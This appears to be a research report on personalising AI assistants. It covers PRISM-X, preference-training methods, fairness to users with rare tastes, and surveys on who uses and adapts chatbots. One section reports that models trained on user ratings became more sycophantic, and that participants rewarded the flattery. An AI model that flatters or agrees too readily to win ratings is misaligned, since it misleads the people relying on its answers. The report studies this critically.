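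Among the 992 people who finished the study, those whose system had the profile rated it as much more personalised than the control group rated theirs. But they didn't rate it as more competent, and their ratings of its usefulness rose over the five days at about the same rate as the control group's.

This is a small gain for 26 minutes, although the survey wasn't designed to be efficient. It collected facts about people's lives and personalities, few of which determine how a person wants an answer written. Elena could complete such a survey and still get bulleted lists, whereas answering a single question about lists would have taken her a few seconds.

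### PRISM-X

PRISM-X is the most informative experiment on what teaching achieves, because real people judged models trained on their own earlier ratings. In the original PRISM study in 2023, 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the responses, giving about 46 ratings each on average. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues invited them back for PRISM-X, and 530 people, born in 52 countries and living in 32, took part.

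Each participant compared four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained on its own preference data.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model with further training on everybody's PRISM ratings, without a record of whose was whose.
- The personalised model was also trained on everybody's ratings, but it knew who had given each one.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant in words. For some participants this contained only demographic details, and for others it also included a summary of their earlier preferences. Half the participants got a version based on a larger Llama model.

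The pooled model's training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's probability during training as its score:

s(response) = c × log(new probability / original probability)

The constant c controls how far the model may move from the original. DPO then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training raises the probability of responses people chose relative to those they rejected.

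The personalised model used a variant called P-DPO. Each user has an embedding, in this case a block of ten learned vectors that the software places in front of the prompt, where words would normally go. Every embedding is a weighted mixture of the same shared components, so users with few ratings can still benefit from what others taught the model. There is also a generic embedding for people the model has never met. For a comparison in which user u preferred A to B, training minimises

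−[α log σ(s_u(A) − s_u(B)) + (1 − α) log σ(s₀(A) − s₀(B))]

The first part uses the person's own embedding and the second uses the generic one. Every comparison therefore teaches the model about both this user and users in general, and α sets the balance. A developer who trains a personalised model this way also gets a default. PRISM-X didn't test that default because the model had an embedding for every participant.

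The participants had four conversations, one each about a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message, saw four models' anonymously labelled responses side by side, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

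| Model | Share of first choices | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly bid, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The pooled model achieved about two-thirds of the personalised model's gain in first choices, and about three-quarters of its gain in ratings and bids. The personalised model's remaining advantage was small. It was significant for ratings, narrowly missed significance for first choices and bids, and disappeared when participants named their favourite after the full conversation. For these participants, a default trained on a diverse population provided most of the benefit of personal training without further effort from them.

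The gain from personal training depends on how users disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 users firmly prefer answer A and 40 firmly prefer B. A system that doesn't know who is asking can satisfy at most 60 of them, while one that does can satisfy all 100. If instead the two answers are so similar that every user would pick A 60% of the time, knowing who is asking doesn't help. Barreto and colleagues prove more generally that knowing the user never lowers the best achievable result and raises it only where users' preferences point in different directions. The small margin in PRISM-X could mean that many of the judgements were like the second case, or that the embeddings captured only some of the firm disagreements.

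Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people with different preferences tend to ask about different things, so a pooled model can learn what suits people who ask a certain kind of question. If participants returned to the topics they had raised two years earlier, the pooled model may already have been partly fitted to them.

The participants made up a third of the people whose data trained the pooled model, so someone outside that group might find the pooled default less suitable. Each person also gave only about 46 ratings, which is few for model training, and more ratings per person might have widened the gap.

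The prompted model's poor performance is surprising, because custom instructions and memory in commercial products also work by adding text about the user. It was also given far more of this text than the personalised model needed, between 175 and 581 tokens (fragments of words) compared with ten. But the researchers used small models and did little to refine the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models. Shenfeld and colleagues got a better result using instructions that PRISM participants had written themselves. Simulated judges preferred responses based on these instructions to untailored ones 62% of the time, although reward factorisation reached 77% with only five answers. The PRISM-X result is therefore weak evidence that the sentence in Elena's settings would work poorly.

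### Longer and more flattering answers

Some of the improvement in PRISM-X came from qualities, such as length, that a user might not want on reflection. The first responses of the pooled and personalised models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a response being chosen.

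At that rate, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The pooled model's odds of being chosen were 1.31 times the generic model's, so length could account for most of its advantage. When the researchers controlled for length, the pooled model lost much of its lead, the prompted model's deficit shrank by much of its size, and the personalised model kept a significant advantage. The claim that a diverse default captures most of the gain is therefore weaker for the answers' content than for their overall appeal.

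A 355-character answer is only about 60 words long, and people who prefer 60 words to 50 may still dislike 600. That is a reply to Elena if she worries that this kind of training makes default answers longer.

The two newly trained models, pooled and personalised, were also more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed too readily and flattered the user. GPT-5.4 scored every model's responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. These two models scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on behaving like a friend. They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity, which is a more desirable trait.

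Participants rewarded all three traits, even after the researchers adjusted for length. One more point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, so half a point corresponds to about 1.1 points, compared with the personalised model's total lead of only 1.5 points over the pooled one. One more point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, so participants valued useful detail more than flattery. A ten-minute test can't show whether people are better off with an assistant that agrees with them for months. A system that learns from ratings will also learn to flatter people who rate flattery highly.

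### People prefer the methods that ask more of them

After the experiment, the PRISM-X participants rated six ways of personalising an AI system for usefulness, comfort and control. Active methods averaged 74.2 out of 100 and passive methods 52.5. Broken down by method, the averages were approximately:

| Method | Kind | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stated in the user's own words | Active | 76 |
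| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic details | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, tracked by camera | Passive | 36 |

The passive average is low partly because it includes camera tracking, which no ordinary chatbot needs. The more realistic choice is between writing an instruction and letting the company use past chats, where the gap is 12 points overall. The gap is only about six points for usefulness, compared with about 15 for the sense of control and 14 for comfort. People seem to expect chat history to work fairly well, but they like it less than writing instructions.

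The methods people find most acceptable also take the most effort, which makes it hard to reduce the effort of teaching without using methods people like less. Survey participants didn't face that trade-off, because they rated the methods on sliders without having to spend any time on the ones they favoured. They had also joined two paid studies that consisted largely of rating AI answers, the second at £12 an hour, so they were probably more willing to rate answers than most people. Few users of actual products seem to teach them deliberately. Only 25 out of 80 ChatGPT users had ever asked it to remember something.

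### How long until the effort pays for itself?

The bids allow a rough comparison between the time teaching takes and its benefit. The following calculation takes the time from Akbulut and colleagues' survey and the benefit from PRISM-X, so the people who spent the 26 minutes were not the people who made the bids, and the survey didn't train the model they were bidding on.

At $20 an hour, 26 minutes of a user's time is worth $8.67. PRISM-X participants bid $0.43 a week more for the personalised model than for the generic one, but only $0.10 a week more than for the pooled one. If a 26-minute survey produced the personalised model's improvement, a user starting from the generic model would recover that $8.67 in about 20 weeks, while a user who already had a good pooled default would need about 87.

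The second figure is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the $0.10 gap runs from almost nothing to about $0.19. Repayment could take anywhere from 46 weeks to effectively forever. If a shorter method, with eight comparisons taking two to three minutes in total, produced the same improvement, it would cost $0.67 to $1.00 and pay for itself in about two weeks against the generic model, or seven to ten weeks against the pooled one.

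If the benefits of teaching take a long time to outweigh the effort, teaching is reasonable only if preferences last. In PRISM-X, they mostly did. When participants saw the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that they had written almost two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made changes when offered the chance, but the changes were usually small. The AI system is less likely to last that long, and a user who switches companies may have to start teaching again.

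The bids are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody could actually buy a subscription. Participants moved a slider between $0 and $10, under rules designed to make an honest bid the best strategy. If their bid for a randomly selected model was at least its cost price, they would get the subscription at that price, so bidding low could only lose them a deal they wanted. The average bid was $2.96 a week, and 18% of bids were zero. A quiz beforehand included two questions about the price a bidder would pay. Bids were about $0.50 lower for each one answered correctly, but adjusting for this did not change the gaps between the models.

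Income also distorts the comparison, because what people will pay for an improvement depends on how much they would miss the money as well as how much it helps them. Suppose Elena lives on $300 a week and her neighbour on $1,500, and the improvement helps them equally. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth a fifth as much to someone with five times the income. On that assumption, if the neighbour would pay $0.50 a week, Elena would pay $0.10. At $20 an hour, the 26 minutes are worth about $8.67, which the improvement would make up for in 17 weeks by the neighbour's valuation and 87 weeks by Elena's.

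Valuing Elena's time at a fifth of the neighbour's, or $4 an hour, brings her back to 17 weeks. But that treats half an hour of her life as worth a fifth as much as half an hour of her neighbour's. If she works two jobs and cares for a parent, free time may be what she has least of. The PRISM-X analysis doesn't adjust the bids for income, and it puts people in 32 countries on the same dollar scale. A company that used such bids to decide whose preferences to invest more in would favour the users with the most money to spend.

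## Do people with uncommon preferences get less for the same effort?

A few answers can be enough for an average user because the system infers the rest of their preferences from what earlier users liked. This works less well for someone whose tastes few earlier users shared.

Suppose nine in ten users like bulleted answers and one in ten, including Elena, likes prose. The software asks new users to choose between pairs of answers, and users who like a style are three times as likely to choose it as users who like the other. Before Elena has answered anything, the odds are 9 to 1 that she likes bullets. The software therefore starts with the right guess for most users, while Elena has to correct a wrong one through her choices.

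| Elena's Y-like choices | Odds, X to Y | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 90% |

After two answers from Elena, the software rates X and Y as equally likely, and the third makes Y the better guess. She needs four before the software's confidence about her matches its confidence about an X user at the start. The number of answers needed rises slowly as a type gets rarer. If only one user in 100 were a Y, she would need five consistent answers, instead of three, to make Y the better guess.

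Real people are less consistent. Suppose users pick their own type's option 75% of the time, which keeps the ratio at three. After three answers, the software guesses right for 98% of X users but only 42% of Y users, because all three choices must be Y-like to outweigh the starting odds. If it ignored how common the types are, it would be right for 84% of each type. But its accuracy across all users would fall from 93% to 84%, so a developer who looks only at the average will choose the version that is worse for Elena.

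She can shorten the process by saying what she wants. If Y users are 100 times as likely as X users to write "no lists", writing it moves the odds from 9 to 1 against Y to about 11 to 1 in favour. In practice, such statements may help models less. When Zhang and colleagues, who built P-GenRM, gave a judge model each user's written style requirements, its accuracy at predicting choices rose only from 62.4% to 64.2%.

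The example also assumes that the software already knows what Y users like. Research on recommender systems, which suggest things like songs and films, gives reasons to doubt this. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that a system with room for only a simplified version of everyone's tastes may drop the minority's tastes altogether. The system then shows majority users their favourite items and minority users popular items they don't like. *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a system needs more passes through the training data to reach its best accuracy for niche users than for others. A developer who stops training when the average user is well served may therefore stop too early for niche users.

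### Equal effort, unequal accuracy

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in reward models. They trained the models on 20 comparisons from each simulated user and tested them on 20 more, so every user supplied the same amount of information.

The study depends on the support rate, which is how common a user's pattern of preferences is. The researchers defined it differently for their two datasets:

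- Personal-LLM has 100 simulated users. For each comparison a user made, the researchers calculated the share of other users who would have chosen the same answer, then averaged these shares. The 15% of users with the lowest averages formed the minority.
- DSP has 500 simulated users, each of whom prefers one of five styles. The support rate is the share of users with the same style. Academic style has 60% of users and business style 25%. Entertainment, literature and "normal" have 5% each and form the minority.

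The table shows how often each method predicted the user's choice correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, not personalised | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
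| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL infers a hidden description of each user from their comparisons, and GPO learns to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. P-RLHF learns an embedding for each user, much as the personalised model in PRISM-X does.

Every method served minority users worse than majority users. On DSP, the pooled model did worse for minority users than a coin toss, which isn't surprising given the test's design. The researchers paired each user's preferred style with one of the other four at random. For a minority user, half of these alternatives are in a majority style. A model that always scores the majority styles higher gets all of those pairs wrong and about half of the rest right, so it is right about 25% of the time.

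Whether users with uncommon preferences get less for the same effort depends on whether "less" refers to improvement or to final accuracy. On Personal-LLM, switching from the pooled model to P-RLHF raised accuracy by 13.7 points for the minority and 1.4 points for the majority. On DSP, the minority gained 38 points and the majority gained nothing. Minority users benefited far more from personalisation but still ended up with less accurate predictions. GPO had the opposite effect on Personal-LLM, making predictions 22.7 points worse for the minority and about one point better for the majority. Because the minority was only one user in seven, overall accuracy fell by less than three points, so a company that checked only the overall figure could miss how much worse the system had become for them.

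These users are artificial, however. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) created the ones behind the first dataset by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. A single setting controls how even the mixture is. At 0.01, Zollo and colleagues found that users clustered tightly around the ten originals. Zhao and colleagues set it lower, to 0.001, so most of their users are probably near-copies of one reward model, and the 15 minority users may represent only one or two unusual ones. An unusual reward model may have a distinctive taste, or it may just be worse at judging answers. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users closely resemble people. In DSP, the "normal" style, an ordinary answer with no role-play, oddly counts as a minority taste.

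### A specialist for each group

PAFO, the method that did best for the minority, relies on distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. It has four steps:

1. The developer trains a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons. This model fits the majority best, so it serves as the majority's specialist.
2. The developer copies it and continues training the copy on one minority group's comparisons alone. Each minority group gets its own specialist in this way.
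3. For every training comparison, the specialist for that user's group calculates how much higher it scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. The logistic function turns this gap into a probability.
4. The final model starts as a copy of a minority specialist. The developer trains it on all the comparisons to match the specialists' probabilities and also to predict the recorded choices.

The last step minimises

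α × (error on recorded choices) + (1 − α) × (error on specialists' probabilities)

where α sets the balance. The company needs to know each user's group during training but not afterwards, when a single model serves everyone.

A minority specialist used alone was right for 86.7% of minority comparisons on Personal-LLM, but its accuracy for the majority dropped to 74.5%. On DSP, its accuracy was 82.7% for the minority and 49.4% for the majority. PAFO avoids most of the harm to the majority but also loses most of the benefit to the minority. On Personal-LLM, the specialist improved minority accuracy by 16 points over P-RLHF, while PAFO improved it by fewer than five.

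Reweighting, a simpler method, counts each minority comparison as more than one during training. Compared with P-RLHF on DSP, it raised minority accuracy by three points and lowered majority accuracy by two. On Personal-LLM, it improved both.

The evidence that PAFO is better than reweighting is weak. The 15 minority users on Personal-LLM had only 300 test comparisons in total, and PAFO beat reweighting by five of them and P-RLHF by 14. Zhao and colleagues also tried only mild reweighting, with weights from 1.1 to 1.3. A weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the training signal from 15% to about 19%, but giving the two groups equal influence would take a weight of nearly six. Stronger reweighting might have helped the minority more, though perhaps it would also have hurt the majority more.

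Separate models avoid the conflict between groups, but they need much more data from each person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, a shared personalised model captured them partly, and a separate reward model captured them well. But the separate models learned from many thousands of comparisons, far more than Elena would ever make. Training on one user's preferences also lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

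### Borrowing from similar users

A company can look for earlier users who resemble Elena instead of training a model for her. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a network that connects users to the answers they liked or disliked. After a new user makes a few choices, the software finds earlier users who liked the same answers and checks how well each one's predicted preferences fit those choices. It then represents the new user as a weighted average of these earlier users, as Peng and colleagues' system for phone screens does. About eight answers were enough, with no further training.

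CoPL is most useful where people disagree. In a version of the test with two preference groups, a pooled model was right 74.5% of the time when both groups preferred the same answer, but only 49.9% of the time when they didn't. CoPL was nearly as accurate as a model given each user's group. However, Choi and colleagues divided their 10,000 simulated users evenly among the groups, so every newcomer resembled thousands of earlier users. The test therefore doesn't cover people with rare preferences.

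Peng and colleagues' system had 20 earlier people to draw on. If 5% of the population share Elena's tastes, there is about a 36% chance that none of those 20 do. If 1% share them, the chance is about 82%, but it falls to about 5% with 300 earlier people. Enlarging the pool helps people with rare preferences most, because a small pool already represents common tastes well.

When no other user is a good match, the software still has to rely on the nearest users. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how this makes recommendations worse for niche users, because the nearest users don't fully reflect their tastes. Even typical users may gain little from crude matching. Dong and colleagues gave each new user the reward model of the most similar earlier user, which barely beat the pooled model. Zollo and colleagues searched 10,000 simulated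 users for similar ones and found only a small improvement over using the new user's own history.

### Why earlier users need to differ

Reward factorisation describes Elena with weights on shared base scores, so it can serve her even if no earlier user had her combination of tastes. But the software first has to learn the base scores from earlier users, and those users must differ from each other in the tastes that the scores are meant to capture.

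Suppose every earlier user cares equally about brevity and plain wording. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two scores, so the software can't tell how much of an answer's appeal comes from each. This doesn't matter for users who share that preference, but it does for Elena, a new user who cares only about plain wording. The software could have separated the two if a few earlier users had cared only about brevity.

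Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a formal condition. If w is a user's list of weights, it is sufficient that

average over users of (w · v)² > 0 for every direction v

where v is any combination of the base scores other than zero. In the example, w is (1, 1) for everybody. For the direction (1, −1), which trades plain wording for brevity, w · v is 0 for every user, so the condition fails. One user with weights (1, 0) is enough to satisfy it. Kang's full condition is less demanding, because it ignores directions that could never change which answer is best for someone.

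The theorems concern regret, the total value users lose because the system gives them something other than their best answer. If users are diverse enough, regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If they aren't, Kang proves that regret can keep growing without limit, though more and more slowly, for any learning method in a broad class. It is less clear how essential diversity is when a company learns from data it has already collected, because Kang's main theorem for that case doesn't list diversity among its assumptions.

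A fixed limit can also be very high. If one user in 1,000 cares only about brevity, the condition holds, but the software rarely records a choice that separates brevity from plain wording. In Kang's main simulation, regret levelled off within 200,000 rounds shared among ten users, or about 20,000 choices each. This result supports the theory, but we can infer little from it about someone who will answer eight questions.

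The theory suggests that unusual users' choices teach the software distinctions that the majority's choices can't, which helps later users with uncommon tastes. The first such users add the most new information to the pool, though they get the least help from it.

### Is the gap as large for real people?

Evidence from real people is more reassuring but not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on 720 PRISM participants, whom their software had sorted into groups with similar preferences. Each group supplied between 18 and 930 test comparisons. Accuracy was 65.3% averaged by comparison and 65.2% when every group had equal weight. It would have dropped more if small groups did much worse. Accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%.

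This is the best evidence against a large penalty for uncommon preferences. But the software puts everyone in a group, even people who don't fit well in any. A person with very unusual tastes could be in a large group and get poor predictions without affecting the comparison between large and small groups.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, looked at individuals and found a much wider gap. Their reward model was right 64.8% of the time for PRISM participants overall, but only 37.9% of the time for the worst-served tenth. Its training gave extra weight to people whose choices were hard to predict. Without that weighting, accuracy for the worst-served tenth was 37.5%.

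The gap may be mostly chance, because the worst-served tenth were identified by their test results. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37% by chance. Participants in this study had only about six conversations each, half of them for testing, so luck could plausibly explain much of the result. People with common tastes can also be hard to predict if they choose inconsistently.

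Real datasets may contain few people who disagree with the majority as consistently as the simulated minorities do. Dong and colleagues examined five paid raters who had each compared many summaries of Reddit posts. Each rater agreed with the group's majority 81% to 87% of the time, and personalisation made little difference. The sample is narrow, but the comparison suggests that the gaps of 30 to 50 points between simulated groups exaggerate what most users would experience.

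Having an uncommon preference is also different from being socially disadvantaged. A wealthy lawyer who wants every answer in verse has a very low support rate, while someone with little money and schooling may want the same short, clear answers as most people. Zhao and colleagues note that rarity need not follow demographic lines. A company that improved its service for users with low support rates would help the lawyer, but might do nothing for a person with common preferences who has no time to teach the system.

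## Who does the teaching, and who stays with the default?

The experiments on teaching recruit people who already use AI systems, pay them and show them what to do. Outside these experiments, people can lack an assistant that suits them because they don't use AI, use it but get poor results, or use it but never adapt it to themselves. National surveys give strong evidence that income, education and age affect whether people use AI. The evidence on skill is weaker because researchers have mostly measured skill indirectly. The evidence on who adapts a system is the weakest, and hardly any of it covers income or education.

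### Who uses AI at all

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so every day. The US Census Bureau asked about AI more broadly in June 2025, and *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) gives the results by income and education. In March 2026, the Bureau asked workers about AI in their jobs, and *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports the results.

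| What people reported | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | 41% of lower-income adults | 66% of upper-income adults |
| Using chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | 23% of people aged 65 and over | 66% of people aged 18 to 29 |
| AI use in the past two months (Bailey) | 42% with household income under $25,000 | 77% with household income of $150,000 or more |
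| AI use in the past two months (Bailey) | 33% without a high school diploma | 75% with a bachelor's degree |
| Using AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise (U.S. Census Bureau) | 16% with a high school diploma or less | 46% with a bachelor's degree or higher |

The June 2025 figures may exaggerate the gap between individuals. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*, people reported whether anyone in their household had used AI. A parent who has never used it counts as a user if a child has, and richer households tend to have more members. Gottfried and colleagues asked about the respondent's own use and adjusted incomes for household size and local prices. They still found a 25-point gap between lower-income and upper-income adults. The Phoenix Center's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* reports a regression on 7,209 adults from the Census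 survey, in which AI use rose strongly with education and income and fell with age.

The gap also depends on the product. The research institute Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026. Of those who had used ChatGPT in the past week, 60.3% lived in households earning $100,000 or more, compared with 50% of all adults. This implies that adults above that line were about one and a half times as likely to use ChatGPT weekly as adults below it. For Claude the share was 79.8%, which implies that adults above the line were roughly four times as likely to use it, although the survey reached only 201 Claude users. Meta AI's users were poorer than the general public, with 36.5% above the line. Each company offers its own settings and memory, so people with different incomes also tend to have different tools for teaching AI their preferences.

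In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 20% of lower-income adults and 4% of upper-income adults had never heard of chatbots. Leaving them out raises the share who use chatbots to about 51% and 69% respectively, so awareness could account for nearly a third of the gap in use between the two groups. Much of the remaining non-use looks deliberate. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use chatbots. But it is hard to be interested in something without having seen what it can do, so these answers don't show that non-users would gain nothing.

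Differences between countries appear larger than those within the United States. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026, mostly in middle- and high-income countries. It also cites a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of people in the UK had used a language model at least once and 35% used one every week. The definitions differ too much for an exact ranking, but that difference can't explain a gap this wide.

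### Is the gap in use closing?

The gap between men and women has nearly closed, except in daily use. In 2024, American men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues now find that 50% of men and 47% of women use them, although men are still more likely to use them daily (27% against 20%). People in their thirties and forties have caught up with those under 30. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also describes growth across age groups and countries, and among users with typically feminine names.

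The evidence on income is older and less encouraging. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) tracked web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 through 2024. Richer and younger households took up ChatGPT faster, and the gap widened over the period. But the study excluded phones, so if people with less money rely more on their phones, it will have missed more of their use.

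Use of Claude has become more even across American states but less even across countries. *Learning curves* (2026), an edition of Anthropic's regular report on how people use Claude, compares use per working-age person. The five states with the highest use accounted for 30% of the American total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. At that pace, the states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years. The share of the top 20 countries rose from 45% to 48%. These figures cover only Claude, whose users are a small and unusually well-off part of the public.

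People can take up AI quickly when someone shows them what to do. Bailey cites Google research in which a single training session tripled daily AI use among women in the UK. That makes it less likely that the remaining gaps reflect fixed differences in what people want.

### Who uses it well

Most evidence about skill comes from what people type, not from direct tests that give people from different backgrounds the same task and compare the results. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers, nearly all living in the UK or the United States, and collected 6,482 prompts they had previously sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower (steps 1 to 3), middle (4 to 7) and upper (8 to 10) classes.

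Upper-class participants used chatbots more often. Upper- and middle-class participants used them more for writing, coding, mathematics and data analysis, while lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general conversation and factual questions. Daily smartphone use was about the same in all three classes, but lower-class participants were less likely to use a laptop or tablet every day. This supports the suspicion that browsing data from home computers overstates the gap in chatbot use. The difference in devices may also affect teaching, because long instructions are harder to write on a phone.

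The prompts differed in length, but not in the direction one might expect:

| Class | Average words per prompt | Average concreteness of words (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 27.0 | 2.66 |
| Middle | 22.3 | 2.63 |
| Upper | 18.4 | 2.57 |

Bassignana and colleagues suggest that upper-class users need fewer words because they have a wider vocabulary. Their tests don't support this. They found no significant difference between the classes in the variety of words used, though prompts may be too limited to reveal one. The difference in tasks could also explain part of the difference in prompt length. Lower-class participants were also more likely to write "hello" and "thank you", which adds words but no information.

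The shorter prompts aren't necessarily better. When Elena adds "short, plain words, no lists" to a question, her prompt gets five words longer and the answer gets closer to what she wants. Lower-class users may be giving the system more guidance in each message. Bassignana and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the replies, so their study shows that habits differ but doesn't show whether skill does. The difference in wording is also small. A simple program that predicted the writer's class from only the words of a prompt scored 39, where perfect prediction scores 100 and always naming the most common class scores 25.

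*Learning curves* comes closer to measuring results. Anthropic sampled Claude conversations from one week in February 2026 and had Claude judge whether each was successful. It then compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users' success rate was about five percentage points higher. They might have brought easier tasks, so the analysts also compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company. The gap shrank to about three points, or about four once they also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

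This is consistent with people learning by doing, but dropout could produce a gap of the same size. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group give up within six months, the average among those who remain rises to 73.3%, although nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges it can't observe the people who left. Comparing people who do the same task doesn't solve this problem, because those who failed at the task are still missing from the experienced group.

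Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start. Someone who has used Claude for a year has also had more time to write instructions and build up a memory, so part of the gap could come from these rather than from the user's skill. The reported controls don't separate the two. Finally, Claude judges success from the conversation alone, so it can't tell whether a user who stopped writing was satisfied or had given up.

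Well-paid workers are getting more practice with AI. Bailey cites a *Financial Times* and Focaldata poll in which more than 60% of high earners in the US and UK used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. The Census survey of March 2026 found a narrower gap by education among people who use AI at work. Of those with a degree, 75% had used it at least once in the previous week, compared with 59% of those with a high school diploma or less. If practice does build skill, the advantage from experience would be small, at a few points, but it would go mostly to people who already have higher pay or more education.

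### Who knows that the system can learn

Someone who uses AI regularly and well may still not know that it can adapt to them. The most direct evidence comes from *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, who ran a survey and a field study in the United States in April and May 2025. For the field study, they recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers, so the researchers could see how real, personalised systems behaved.

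Before the questions, the ChatGPT users followed written instructions to open their memory bank, the list of facts ChatGPT had stored about them. They had to click on their profile, then Settings, Personalization and Manage memories. They counted the entries and reported whether they had known about the feature.

Of these 400 users, 68% didn't know the memory bank existed. It contained something for 238 of them, and 55% of those people, or about 130, were unaware of it. By implication, about 87% of the people with an empty memory bank were unaware of it too. Gemini at the time personalised its answers from a user's search history instead, which 67% of its users didn't know. People who don't know they have a memory bank can't correct a wrong entry or add a sentence that would save them from repeating themselves.

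The true share may have been even higher. A companion paper, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), reports that 1,606 people began the study and only 800 finished it. Some who left were reluctant to create a chatbot account or log in to one, and they probably knew less about memory than those who stayed. The participants were also mostly aged 25 to 44 and used to online studies.

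Awareness may have risen since then. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of people developing software with AI, 12 of 20 participants were familiar with features such as ChatGPT's memory. But the sample is too small to establish a trend, and people who build software with AI probably know more about its settings than most users do.

### Who can say what they want

People who know a feature exists still have to put their preferences into words. Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 survey respondents to write an instruction telling a chatbot which kinds of question should get personalised answers. The most common request, from 22%, was not to personalise answers about work, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Some asked for it only on "non-serious" questions, which leaves the chatbot to decide what is serious. Many other instructions were vaguer still, such as "Personalize where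 a unique response is required". People's general rules also didn't always match their choices about specific questions.

The survey participants had a harder task than Elena does. They had to write a rule for when a system should use what it knows about them, which few people have thought about. Elena only has to describe the answer she would like, and "no lists" is a clear instruction. The survey is therefore good evidence that people struggle to set general policies for personalisation, but weaker evidence that they can't describe a style.

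In the field study, the researchers also took the ChatGPT users to the custom instructions page and invited them to fill it in if they wanted to. Afterwards, 251 of the 400 said they had told ChatGPT their name. Some had probably done so before the study, and all were earning $12 an hour, so this is weak evidence of how many people write instructions unprompted. But it suggests that many people will supply at least something simple once the page is open in front of them.

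Their effort didn't always have a visible effect. When those 251 people asked ChatGPT for their name, it told 97 of them that it didn't know. A user who tests an instruction this way may conclude that it failed, and either type it again or give up.

### How many people change anything

In ordinary use, most people seem to keep the default settings. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 and asked those who used chatbots at least weekly whether they typically changed the tone, such as making it friendlier or more formal. About three-quarters (74.8%) said they did not.

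That figure comes from people who should find changing a setting easy. The participants belonged to an online research panel, 59% had a degree, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Almost 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in the Ipsos survey for the BBC. Weekly users in the general population may be even less likely to change the tone.

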